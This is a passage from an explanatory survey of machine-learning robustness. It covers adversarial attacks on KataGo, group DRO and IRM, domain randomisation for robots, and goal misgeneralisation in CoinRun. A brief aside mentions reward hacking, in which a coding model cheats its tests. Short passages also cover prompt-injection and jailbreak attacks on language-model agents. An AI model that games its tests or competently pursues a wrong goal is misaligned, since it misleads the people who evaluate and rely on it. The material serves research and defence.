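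### Three defences and their new attackers

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers against each finished program. Computation is in GPU-days and includes training the earlier networks that each side started from.

| Defended program | Its computation | New attacker | Its computation | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with hand-built positions | 33,482 | Cyclic | 4,476 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
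| Same | 33,482 | "Gift" | 1,865 | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | 41,511 | Cyclic | 3,671 | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 28,296 | Cyclic, continued from the earlier rounds | 7,337 | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Same | 28,296 | Cyclic, trained separately | 1,401 | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
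| Vision transformer | 563 | Cyclic | 2,632 | 78% at 65,536 visits |

**Hand-built positions.** In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other versions of the attack. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at only 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the patched networks, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

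The December 2023 network had the same problem and was also vulnerable to the unrelated gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. Wu added positions from both new attackers to the training data in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker for 293 more GPU-days and got the 75% win rate in the table.

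Iterated adversarial training automates the contest between attacker and defender. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network as the defender and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself until its win rate stopped rising. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. Within each round, the defender quickly reached a win rate above 95% at 256 search visits per move, and after nine rounds it beat all the attackers it had trained against.

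The final defender still often lost to the attacker from the ninth round, which it had not trained against. That attacker had the advantage of training alongside the defender through every round, so Tseng and colleagues also trained attackers against only the final version. One of these, using 5% of the defender's total computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original attack had carried over easily to high search, so the nine rounds made KataGo harder to exploit. It is difficult to say how much harder, because the original attacker had also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search.

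The rounds of training also made KataGo a weaker player, although strength and robustness may not inherently conflict in Go. The undefended network it started from won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

Most layers in KataGo's convolutional network combined information from nearby points, but a large ring of stones spans much of the board. Wu had suggested that this design caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

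The original attacker had never trained against this program, yet it won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After about 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. The result is weaker evidence about whether transformers help somewhat, because this network received less than 3% as much training as the 2022 KataGo network.

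### Few attacks, and little learned from each

Tseng and colleagues blame poor generalisation by the defences and a lack of diversity in the training attacks. The nine rounds illustrate both. Every attacker used a ring, but its size, its location and the shape of the group inside varied. A person who could beat one version would almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn them more or less separately.

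Wu explains why in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Rings differ in size, in the number of liberties on each side, in whether the inner group is safe, and in many other ways, so there are a great many possible combinations. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but they come up often in self-play, while rings are rare. An attacker that finds one working combination has little reason to look for others. Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that nobody knows how to make neural networks truly reliable on them.

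The compute needed to train attackers made the lack of diversity worse. An image classifier can train on new attacks in every batch, but in Go each new attacker took hundreds of GPU-days to train, so the defender learned from only nine. Training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days in total, compared with 282 for the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend finding ways to generate attacks with less compute, as well as training against a whole population of opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for a varied collection of situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker. This could reduce the compute needed and increase diversity, though the defender would still have to generalise from what the search finds.

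### Newer networks

The most encouraging later result came from a change in architecture. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on a million games between strong human players, then had both play the original cyclic attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also stronger in general, so its improvement against the attack didn't come with the loss of playing strength that KataGo had after its nine rounds.

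But Ju and colleagues used the old attacker without retraining it. Hand-built positions had earlier cut that attacker's win rate to about zero, but a retrained version could still beat the defense, so 23.91% is probably a large underestimate of what a new attacker could achieve.

The KataGo project released its own transformer networks in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the commercial analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results against cyclic attacks. The 2024 experiments remain the most informative test of how well KataGo resists new attackers.

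### How far the result carries

Defenses will probably work less well outside Go. A language model accepts any text, so its attackers have far more options than a Go player, and it is often unclear whether an answer counts as a failure. KataGo's great strength at Go gave it little protection, so making other systems more capable may not make them robust. Attackers and defenders of language model agents are already adapting to each other in the same way. *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that if developers train a detector on its prompt injections, the attacker can run its search again against the new detector.

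KataGo's attackers could query a frozen copy as often as they liked, whereas a company running another system can limit queries, watch for repeated probing and update its model. These measures give only partial protection, because attacks transfer between systems. Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and people who had learned the attack used it to beat several programs. An attacker may therefore need access only to an open system that resembles the target.

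Updating a model quickly after an attack could matter more. Tseng and colleagues think attackers have the advantage, since a successful attack usually took a small fraction of the compute used to train the victim. But over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victim to resist them. If an operator notices attacks quickly and can retrain before they do much harm, the attacker has to keep using more compute than the operator. This helps little if a single successful attack would be disastrous, or if the attacker has a permanent copy of the model.

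Attackers can also be more varied when attacks are easy to produce. For language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together and cut the success rate of one adaptive jailbreak method from 45.0% to 7.2%.

Unlike a Go program, which has to keep playing, a medical or driving system might be able to stop and hand over to a person. That helps only if something detects the failure in time, and KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% while it was losing. A programmer could easily write a separate check for rings, but it would have missed the gift attack.

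## Bird photographs and training for the worst-performing group

KataGo's weakness mattered because opponents looked for it. A classifier can also fail without an opponent if it has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

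| Training pictures | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that uses only the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures right, or 95%, and the other 240 wrong. A second classifier that is right 90% of the time in each of the four groups has plainly learned more about birds, but its average accuracy is five points lower, so it scores worse on an objective based on the average. The second classifier does better on worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group a classifier handles worst. It scores 90%, while the first scores 0%.

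### Raising the weight of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains for the worst group directly. It minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. Like adversarial training, this is a min-max problem. It also covers every mixture of the groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and can't exceed the largest of them. A classifier with a low worst-group loss will therefore cope if waterbirds on land go from 1% of the pictures to 50%.

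Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group, starting with equal weights, and repeats three steps.

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example, multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

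Suppose one group has a loss of 2, the other three each have a loss of 0.1, and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the losses didn't change, 100 draws from each group would raise the first group's weight from 25% to 69%. In practice, the extra weight lowers that group's loss, and the weight then shifts to whichever group is doing worst. Tracking the groups' losses and weights adds less than 5% to the running time.

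### Large networks also needed regularisation

At first, group DRO did little. Sagawa and colleagues took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on Waterbirds with the usual settings. It learned all the training pictures perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Once every training loss is near zero, the average and the maximum are both near zero, so there is nothing left to improve under either objective. On new pictures, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO. On a second dataset, it was 41.1% with both methods.

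The networks had overfitted the rare examples. The remedy was much stronger regularisation, meaning any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on large parameters at 10,000 times its usual strength, and also stopping after a single pass through the data. With the penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst-performing group. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because when a network can no longer fit every example, minimising the average error sacrifices accuracy on the rare groups first.

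The model still overfit small groups more, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The final comparison includes a simpler method that draws examples equally often from every group, and each method is tuned separately. The task in CelebA is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and few of its photographs show blond men. The task in MultiNLI is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are a misleading clue. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

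| | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Equal sampling accounted for most of the gain on the two image datasets, and group DRO added three to six points. On the sentence dataset, only group DRO helped. Average accuracy fell by one to four points.

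The Waterbirds result probably makes all the methods look better than they are, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings on a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier if the rare groups were as rare in the validation set as in the training set.

### Searching for patterns that hold everywhere

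Group DRO needs a label for the background of every training picture, whereas invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only a record of where each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with cows and camels, which people usually photograph on grass and in deserts respectively. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that it may not hold in a third, while the link between a cow's shape and the word "cow" stays the same.

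IRM looks for a representation of the input on top of which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. The exact version is very hard to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left(R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\left\lVert\nabla_{w}R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\right\rVert^{2}\right).$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the network, and $w$ is a number that multiplies the network's output. The second term measures whether scaling the output up or down a little would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the network's confidence doesn't fit that environment, and the objective adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared slope of the loss with respect to $w$.

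The main test of IRM used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape predicted the label 75% of the time. Colour predicted it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A network that relies on colour with 85% confidence is too confident in the first and not confident enough in the second, and IRM penalises it for both. In the test environment, colour predicted the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%.

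Group DRO with the two environments as its groups would not have solved this, because colour is the better clue in both environments and therefore in any mixture of them. IRM is designed for the more ambitious goal of predicting what will hold outside the range of the training data.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed how easily invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail. The paper assumes that each input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. When everything is linear and data are unlimited, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. With the same number or fewer, it relies on environmental features.

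The reason is roughly the number of equations compared with the number of unknowns. Suppose grass is a stronger sign of a cow in the second country, and an overcast sky is a stronger sign in the first. Some mixture of grass and sky will then be equally informative in both countries and pass IRM's test, although neither is part of the cow. Each new environment adds an equation that the mixture must satisfy, and each environmental feature adds a weight that can be adjusted to satisfy it. Photographs usually have far more of these features than a dataset has environments, which might be five hospitals or two countries.

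Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for the linear case requires many environments, but they found that two were often enough in experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for non-linear networks, some predictors satisfy IRM's objective almost perfectly and match the ideal predictor on the training environments, yet behave like ordinarily trained ones once the conditions differ enough. If the environmental correlations reverse, the accuracy of these predictors falls to nearly zero. The theorem doesn't establish how often training finds such predictors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that the practical version of IRM's penalty can miss the right invariance and generalise worse than ordinary training.

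### Ordinary training, tuned just as carefully

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for handling new conditions, and their inventors had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ordinary training, IRM and group DRO, using the same setup in a test suite called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped invent IRM, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

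DomainBed has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each experiment trains a network on all but one of a dataset's domains and tests it on the one left out. For every method and left-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings and chose among them by three rules. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

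With settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best method, which matches the statistics of the network's internal features across domains, averaged 67.2%. IRM got 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three rules. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four common datasets, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute to a larger network, varied training pictures and careful tuning.

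Results on the coloured digits depended heavily on how the settings were chosen. When the experimenters could choose settings using data from the hidden domain, IRM averaged 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%, but no such data is available for a truly new environment. When they could use only the training domains, the two scored 51.8% and 52.0%. A network that uses colour does well on held-out pictures from the training domains, so choosing settings by performance on those pictures favours the ones IRM needs to avoid.

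Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that the specialised methods can never help. They also question some of the tasks, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some for training. The results for group DRO call for extra caution because it treated each training domain as a group. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of those groups, and a hidden domain is not such a mixture, so the guarantee never applied.

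### Hospitals, cameras and online comments

Pasted backgrounds and coloured digits are artificial, so Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, animal photographs from new camera traps and satellite pictures from later years. For some datasets they could add examples from the new conditions to the training set. This improved performance on those conditions, which rules out the explanation that they were simply harder.

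All ten showed a substantial drop in performance. A tumour detector trained in the ordinary way scored 93.2% on slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% on slides from another hospital. Group DRO scored 68.4% at the new hospital and IRM 64.2%, but results varied by six to eight points between runs, so these differences mean little. Camera-trap results show more clearly that both methods did worse than ordinary training. On a score out of 100 that counts rare species as much as common ones, ordinary training fell from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones. Group DRO scored 23.9 on the new cameras and IRM 15.1.

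The exception was a dataset of online comments, where the task is to recognise toxic ones and the groups are comments that mention particular demographic groups, such as Muslims or women. A classifier with 92.2% average accuracy got only 56.0% on its worst group, and the specialised methods did better but didn't close the gap. This fits the Waterbirds result, because the groups appear in the training data with labels and only their proportions change. Group DRO addresses that problem, whereas a new hospital or camera doesn't appear in the training data at all.

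The ten datasets don't show how often real shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues chose them for their large drops in performance. They left out several others where the shift made little difference, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that fails on waterbirds in forests may still have learned what waterbirds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by removing the background. An ordinary network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test pictures and 93.7% when the same birds were shown on plain grey. They then trained a network on pictures in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water. It scored 38.4% on normal pictures and 94% on grey.

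The network had evidently learned to recognise both the bird and the background, and gave the background too much weight in its final decision. The last layer makes that decision by multiplying each internal feature by a weight and adding up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replace the last layer and train only the new one, using a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

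| | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Online comments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

The new layer roughly matches group DRO, needs group labels for only a small set of examples, and takes minutes to train even with over a million pictures. Average accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 98.1% to 94.2%, about the same drop as before. An even cruder method, ordinary training on a subset with equal groups, reaches 89.1%. That subset can have at most 224 pictures because only 56 waterbirds on land are available.

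Ordinary training scores 74.9% on Waterbirds here but only 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, which used the same type of network and the same data. The difference presumably comes from tuning, which also affected how well ordinary training did in DomainBed.

These results help explain the disappointing comparisons, because a specialised objective for the whole network has little to add if ordinary training already learns the useful features. But retraining the last layer works only if the network has learned those features. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested pictures with a simple digit above a car or truck. When the digit predicted the answer perfectly in training, they could not reliably recover the type of vehicle from the network's internal signals. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*,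 tried the method on medical data. They found that it can improve performance on the worst group but that the classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

By 2026, scores on Waterbirds had hardly changed. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists group DRO at 91.6% and training a new last layer at 92.3%. On a second dataset the same methods reach only 67.1% and 72.8%, so a high score on Waterbirds is a poor guide to how well a method will do on other datasets.

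### What large pretrained models changed

Many people now classify pictures with a vision-language model such as CLIP instead of training a classifier for each task. The model has learned from at least hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and users check whether a new picture is closer to "a photo of a truck" or "a photo of a sedan". They have no training stage in which to apply group DRO, so any shortcut the model learned from the web data remains in its predictions.

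*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy (1 would mean that the larger model was always more accurate). The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and an extra object, such as a cow or a traffic light, can be misleading clues. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars, a difference that someone choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy would not see.

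The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars, and its quality seems to matter as well. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to the filtering alone. That claim is too strong because the two averages cover different model designs, though their more controlled comparisons also suggest that filtering helps.

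Pretrained models also make targeted repairs easier. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) first trains CLIP and a newer model, SigLIP2, to produce representations that ignore backgrounds, and then trains on the birds. Worst-group accuracy stays above 90% even when every training bird is on the matching background, the case in which Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary network scored 38.4%. Retraining the last layer can't help in that case because it needs some examples of the rare groups. The new method works without them, but its designers had to know that the background was the problem.

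### Someone has to name the groups

Nearly all these methods depend on such knowledge, though it doesn't have to be exact. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the man-or-woman label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the true worst group, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

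But listing every attribute that might matter soon stops working. Those five yes-or-no attributes and hair colour already make 64 groups. Ten such attributes and hair colour would make 2,048, leaving little more than two pictures per group in a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

Some methods guess the groups, so they don't need group labels in the training set. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. It reaches 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It still uses group labels in the validation set to choose its settings, as almost every method does, according to Kirichenko and colleagues.

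*SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a tool that uses captioning models to search for unexpected associations in unlabelled pictures. On Waterbirds, it picked out "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" without any labels for birds or backgrounds. This is encouraging, but the problem with Waterbirds was already well known, and a person would still have to decide which associations are spurious. Kirichenko and colleagues mention networks that learned to detect pneumonia partly from metal tokens that particular hospitals leave in their X-rays. A caption might well omit the token, and nobody would think to make a group for it until the network had failed somewhere else.

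## Robots and game agents trained in varied simulated worlds

The bird classifiers had to learn from a fixed set of photographs, but developers who train a robot or game agent in simulation can generate as many situations as they like, including rare ones. They usually need a simulator anyway, because reinforcement learning takes far more attempts than a real robot could survive. But simulators always get details such as friction, motor delays and the give of soft materials slightly wrong, and a policy can come to depend on those errors much as the classifiers depended on backgrounds.

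Domain randomisation deals with this by training in many inaccurate worlds instead of one. Before each attempt, a program draws new values for friction, masses, lighting, delays and other settings from chosen ranges. No single value is reliable, so the policy has to work across all of them, and if the ranges are wide enough, reality looks like one more variation. The objective is the average

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\left[V(\pi,e)\right],$$

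where $e$ is a world, $P$ is the distribution the program draws from, and $V(\pi,e)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in that world.

The method became popular in 2017. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes an early detector that located real objects to within about 1.5 cm after training only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. Later researchers also varied the simulated physics.

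### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) shows how much randomisation can matter. The researchers trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation, and one of their networks estimated the cube's orientation from camera pictures. Without randomisation, its average error was 4° on simulated pictures and a useless 129° on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

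Someone still has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, real conditions fall outside them, and if they are very wide from the start, the policy learns slowly or not at all. Akkaya and colleagues had spent months tuning ranges by hand for an earlier task, turning a block to a series of requested orientations. Their old policy had averaged 18.8 successful turns in a row, but it averaged 4.0 when they ran it again after changing the robot and the simulator.

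Automatic domain randomisation replaces this tuning with a loop.

1. Start with a single simulated world, using settings measured on the real hand.
2. Pick one setting, such as friction, and fix it at the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw all the other settings at random from theirs.
3. Run the policy in that world and record how many goals it achieves.
4. After enough runs at that end of the range, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outward. If it is below a lower threshold, move it back in.
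5. Between these tests, train the policy in worlds drawn from the current ranges.

Training therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² (9.8 on Earth) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. The loop also varied the cube's size, the delay before a motor responded and the noise in the sensors. The policy gathered about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months.

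Ordinary software computed the moves to solve the cube, so the hand only had to carry them out. Each step was either a quarter-turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top. Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy in ten trials of a fixed sequence of 43 steps, including 26 face turns, the most any cube can require.

| Ranges and training | Source of the face angles | Average steps completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
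|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. The 20% also reflects the length of the task. A hand with a 96% chance of success at each step would complete 43 steps in a row only about 17% of the time.

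Only the two policies trained for two weeks allow a fair comparison of hand-chosen and automatic ranges, because the best policy also had more computing power and several redesigns. The result is clearer on the block task, where, with equal training, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand, while the policy with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The simulated scores did not predict which policy would work better on the robot.

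Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the real hand in ways they had not included in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still turned and flipped the cube several times in each test. They didn't measure success rates, so this shows some tolerance of unfamiliar disturbances but not how much.

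Their simulated tests were more careful. In 10,000 trials, the average time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to 4 during a trial. When they disabled a random joint partway through, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. The policy has a memory that lasts through a trial, and a small network could predict from that memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, although nobody had trained the policy to store this. Randomisation had apparently trained the policy to identify the kind of world it was in and adjust, which is better than using one cautious strategy for every world.

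### Robots in 2026

Domain randomisation is now standard in robot training, but developers rarely rely on it alone. He and Xu describe two common additions: making the simulator more accurate and letting the policy adapt to the real robot as it runs. On one four-legged robot, randomising the physics didn't work until the researchers built a better model of its motors. Randomising over very wide ranges can also make a policy so cautious that it performs worse than it could.

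Touch and soft materials remain difficult. He and Xu review one set of cloth experiments in which a robot trained in randomised simulation succeeded about 90% of the time at the easiest task, but only about 40% of the time at folding a cloth diagonally and 47% at hanging it up. They conclude that "randomizing harder" has helped least with such materials.

Contact also causes trouble with rigid objects. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) describes a robot trained in randomised simulation to pick up objects. When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts, and 53.3% ended in a safety stop. Fitting a gripper that gives way slightly, with no further training, raised successful lifts to 63.3% and cut safety stops to 16.7%. Randomisation had evidently not made the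 policy robust to an error of a few millimetres, and the change of hardware reduced the problem.

Another improvement is to train the policy on several variations at once. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, point out that the usual method shows the policy one random world per attempt. They trained a catching robot on about ten together, so that it learned actions suited to several possible outcomes, and the policy then worked on the real robot without further training. Developers have also used varied training for language model agents. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trains agents on tasks with noisy text, temporary tool failures and irrelevant extra tools, which correspond to sensor noise, motor faults and clutter in robotics.

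### The agent that ran past the coin

All of this is about whether the robot can still do the task. A system can also remain competent under new conditions but use that competence for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The player gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A program generates a new level for each attempt, but during training it always put the coin at the far right end.

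The trained agent got through these levels reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and going right is probably easier to learn.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Under new conditions, the agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward, so it does badly on the real one. In a capability failure, the CoinRun character would die or get stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. Goal misgeneralisation could be more dangerous, because a competent agent can pursue the wrong goal effectively, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. It also differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on a flawed reward,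 as when a coding model cheats its tests. The CoinRun agent scores poorly on a correct reward.

Describing an agent's goal involves some guesswork, since "go to the wall at the end" and "go right" would explain the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. It collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have by accident, so the coin had some influence.

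Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could still find coins anywhere.

Other cases were harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. When they placed the cheese at varied spots around the corner during training, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, going by colour rather than shape.

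Predicting such choices would be useful, but they seem to depend on details of the training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one target and then another often kept their preference for features of the first, even when those features were no longer rewarded. Correcting a wrong goal late in training may therefore leave part of it in place.

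### Why the average hides a wrong goal

In CoinRun, it was enough for 2% of levels to expose the wrong goal, but designers who don't know which wrong goal to expect can't be sure that even 2% of their levels will do so. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and somewhere else in 1%, and, for simplicity, that finding it is worth 1 point however long the agent takes.

| | Cheese in the corner (99%) | Cheese elsewhere (1%) | Average reward | Largest regret |
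|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mouse that goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

The corner-seeking mouse loses only a hundredth of a point on average. It makes a mistake in two or three mazes in a batch of 256, and training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce either mouse.

The last column uses a different measure. Regret is the shortfall between what a policy earns in a world and what the best possible policy would earn there:

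$$G(\pi,e)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',e)-V(\pi,e).$$

Minimax regret training is meant to find the policy whose largest regret across worlds is as small as possible, $\min_\pi\max_e G(\pi,e)$. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1, the highest possible, in the rare mazes, so its largest regret is 1 however rare those mazes are. The method resembles group robust training with worlds in place of groups, but it doesn't require anyone to label the groups beforehand.

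Choosing training mazes for the lowest reward instead of the highest regret would not work, because the search would select impossible mazes. If walls surround the cheese, every policy earns 0 and the mouse can learn nothing. Regret in those mazes is also 0, because even the best policy fails, so a search for high regret would not select them.

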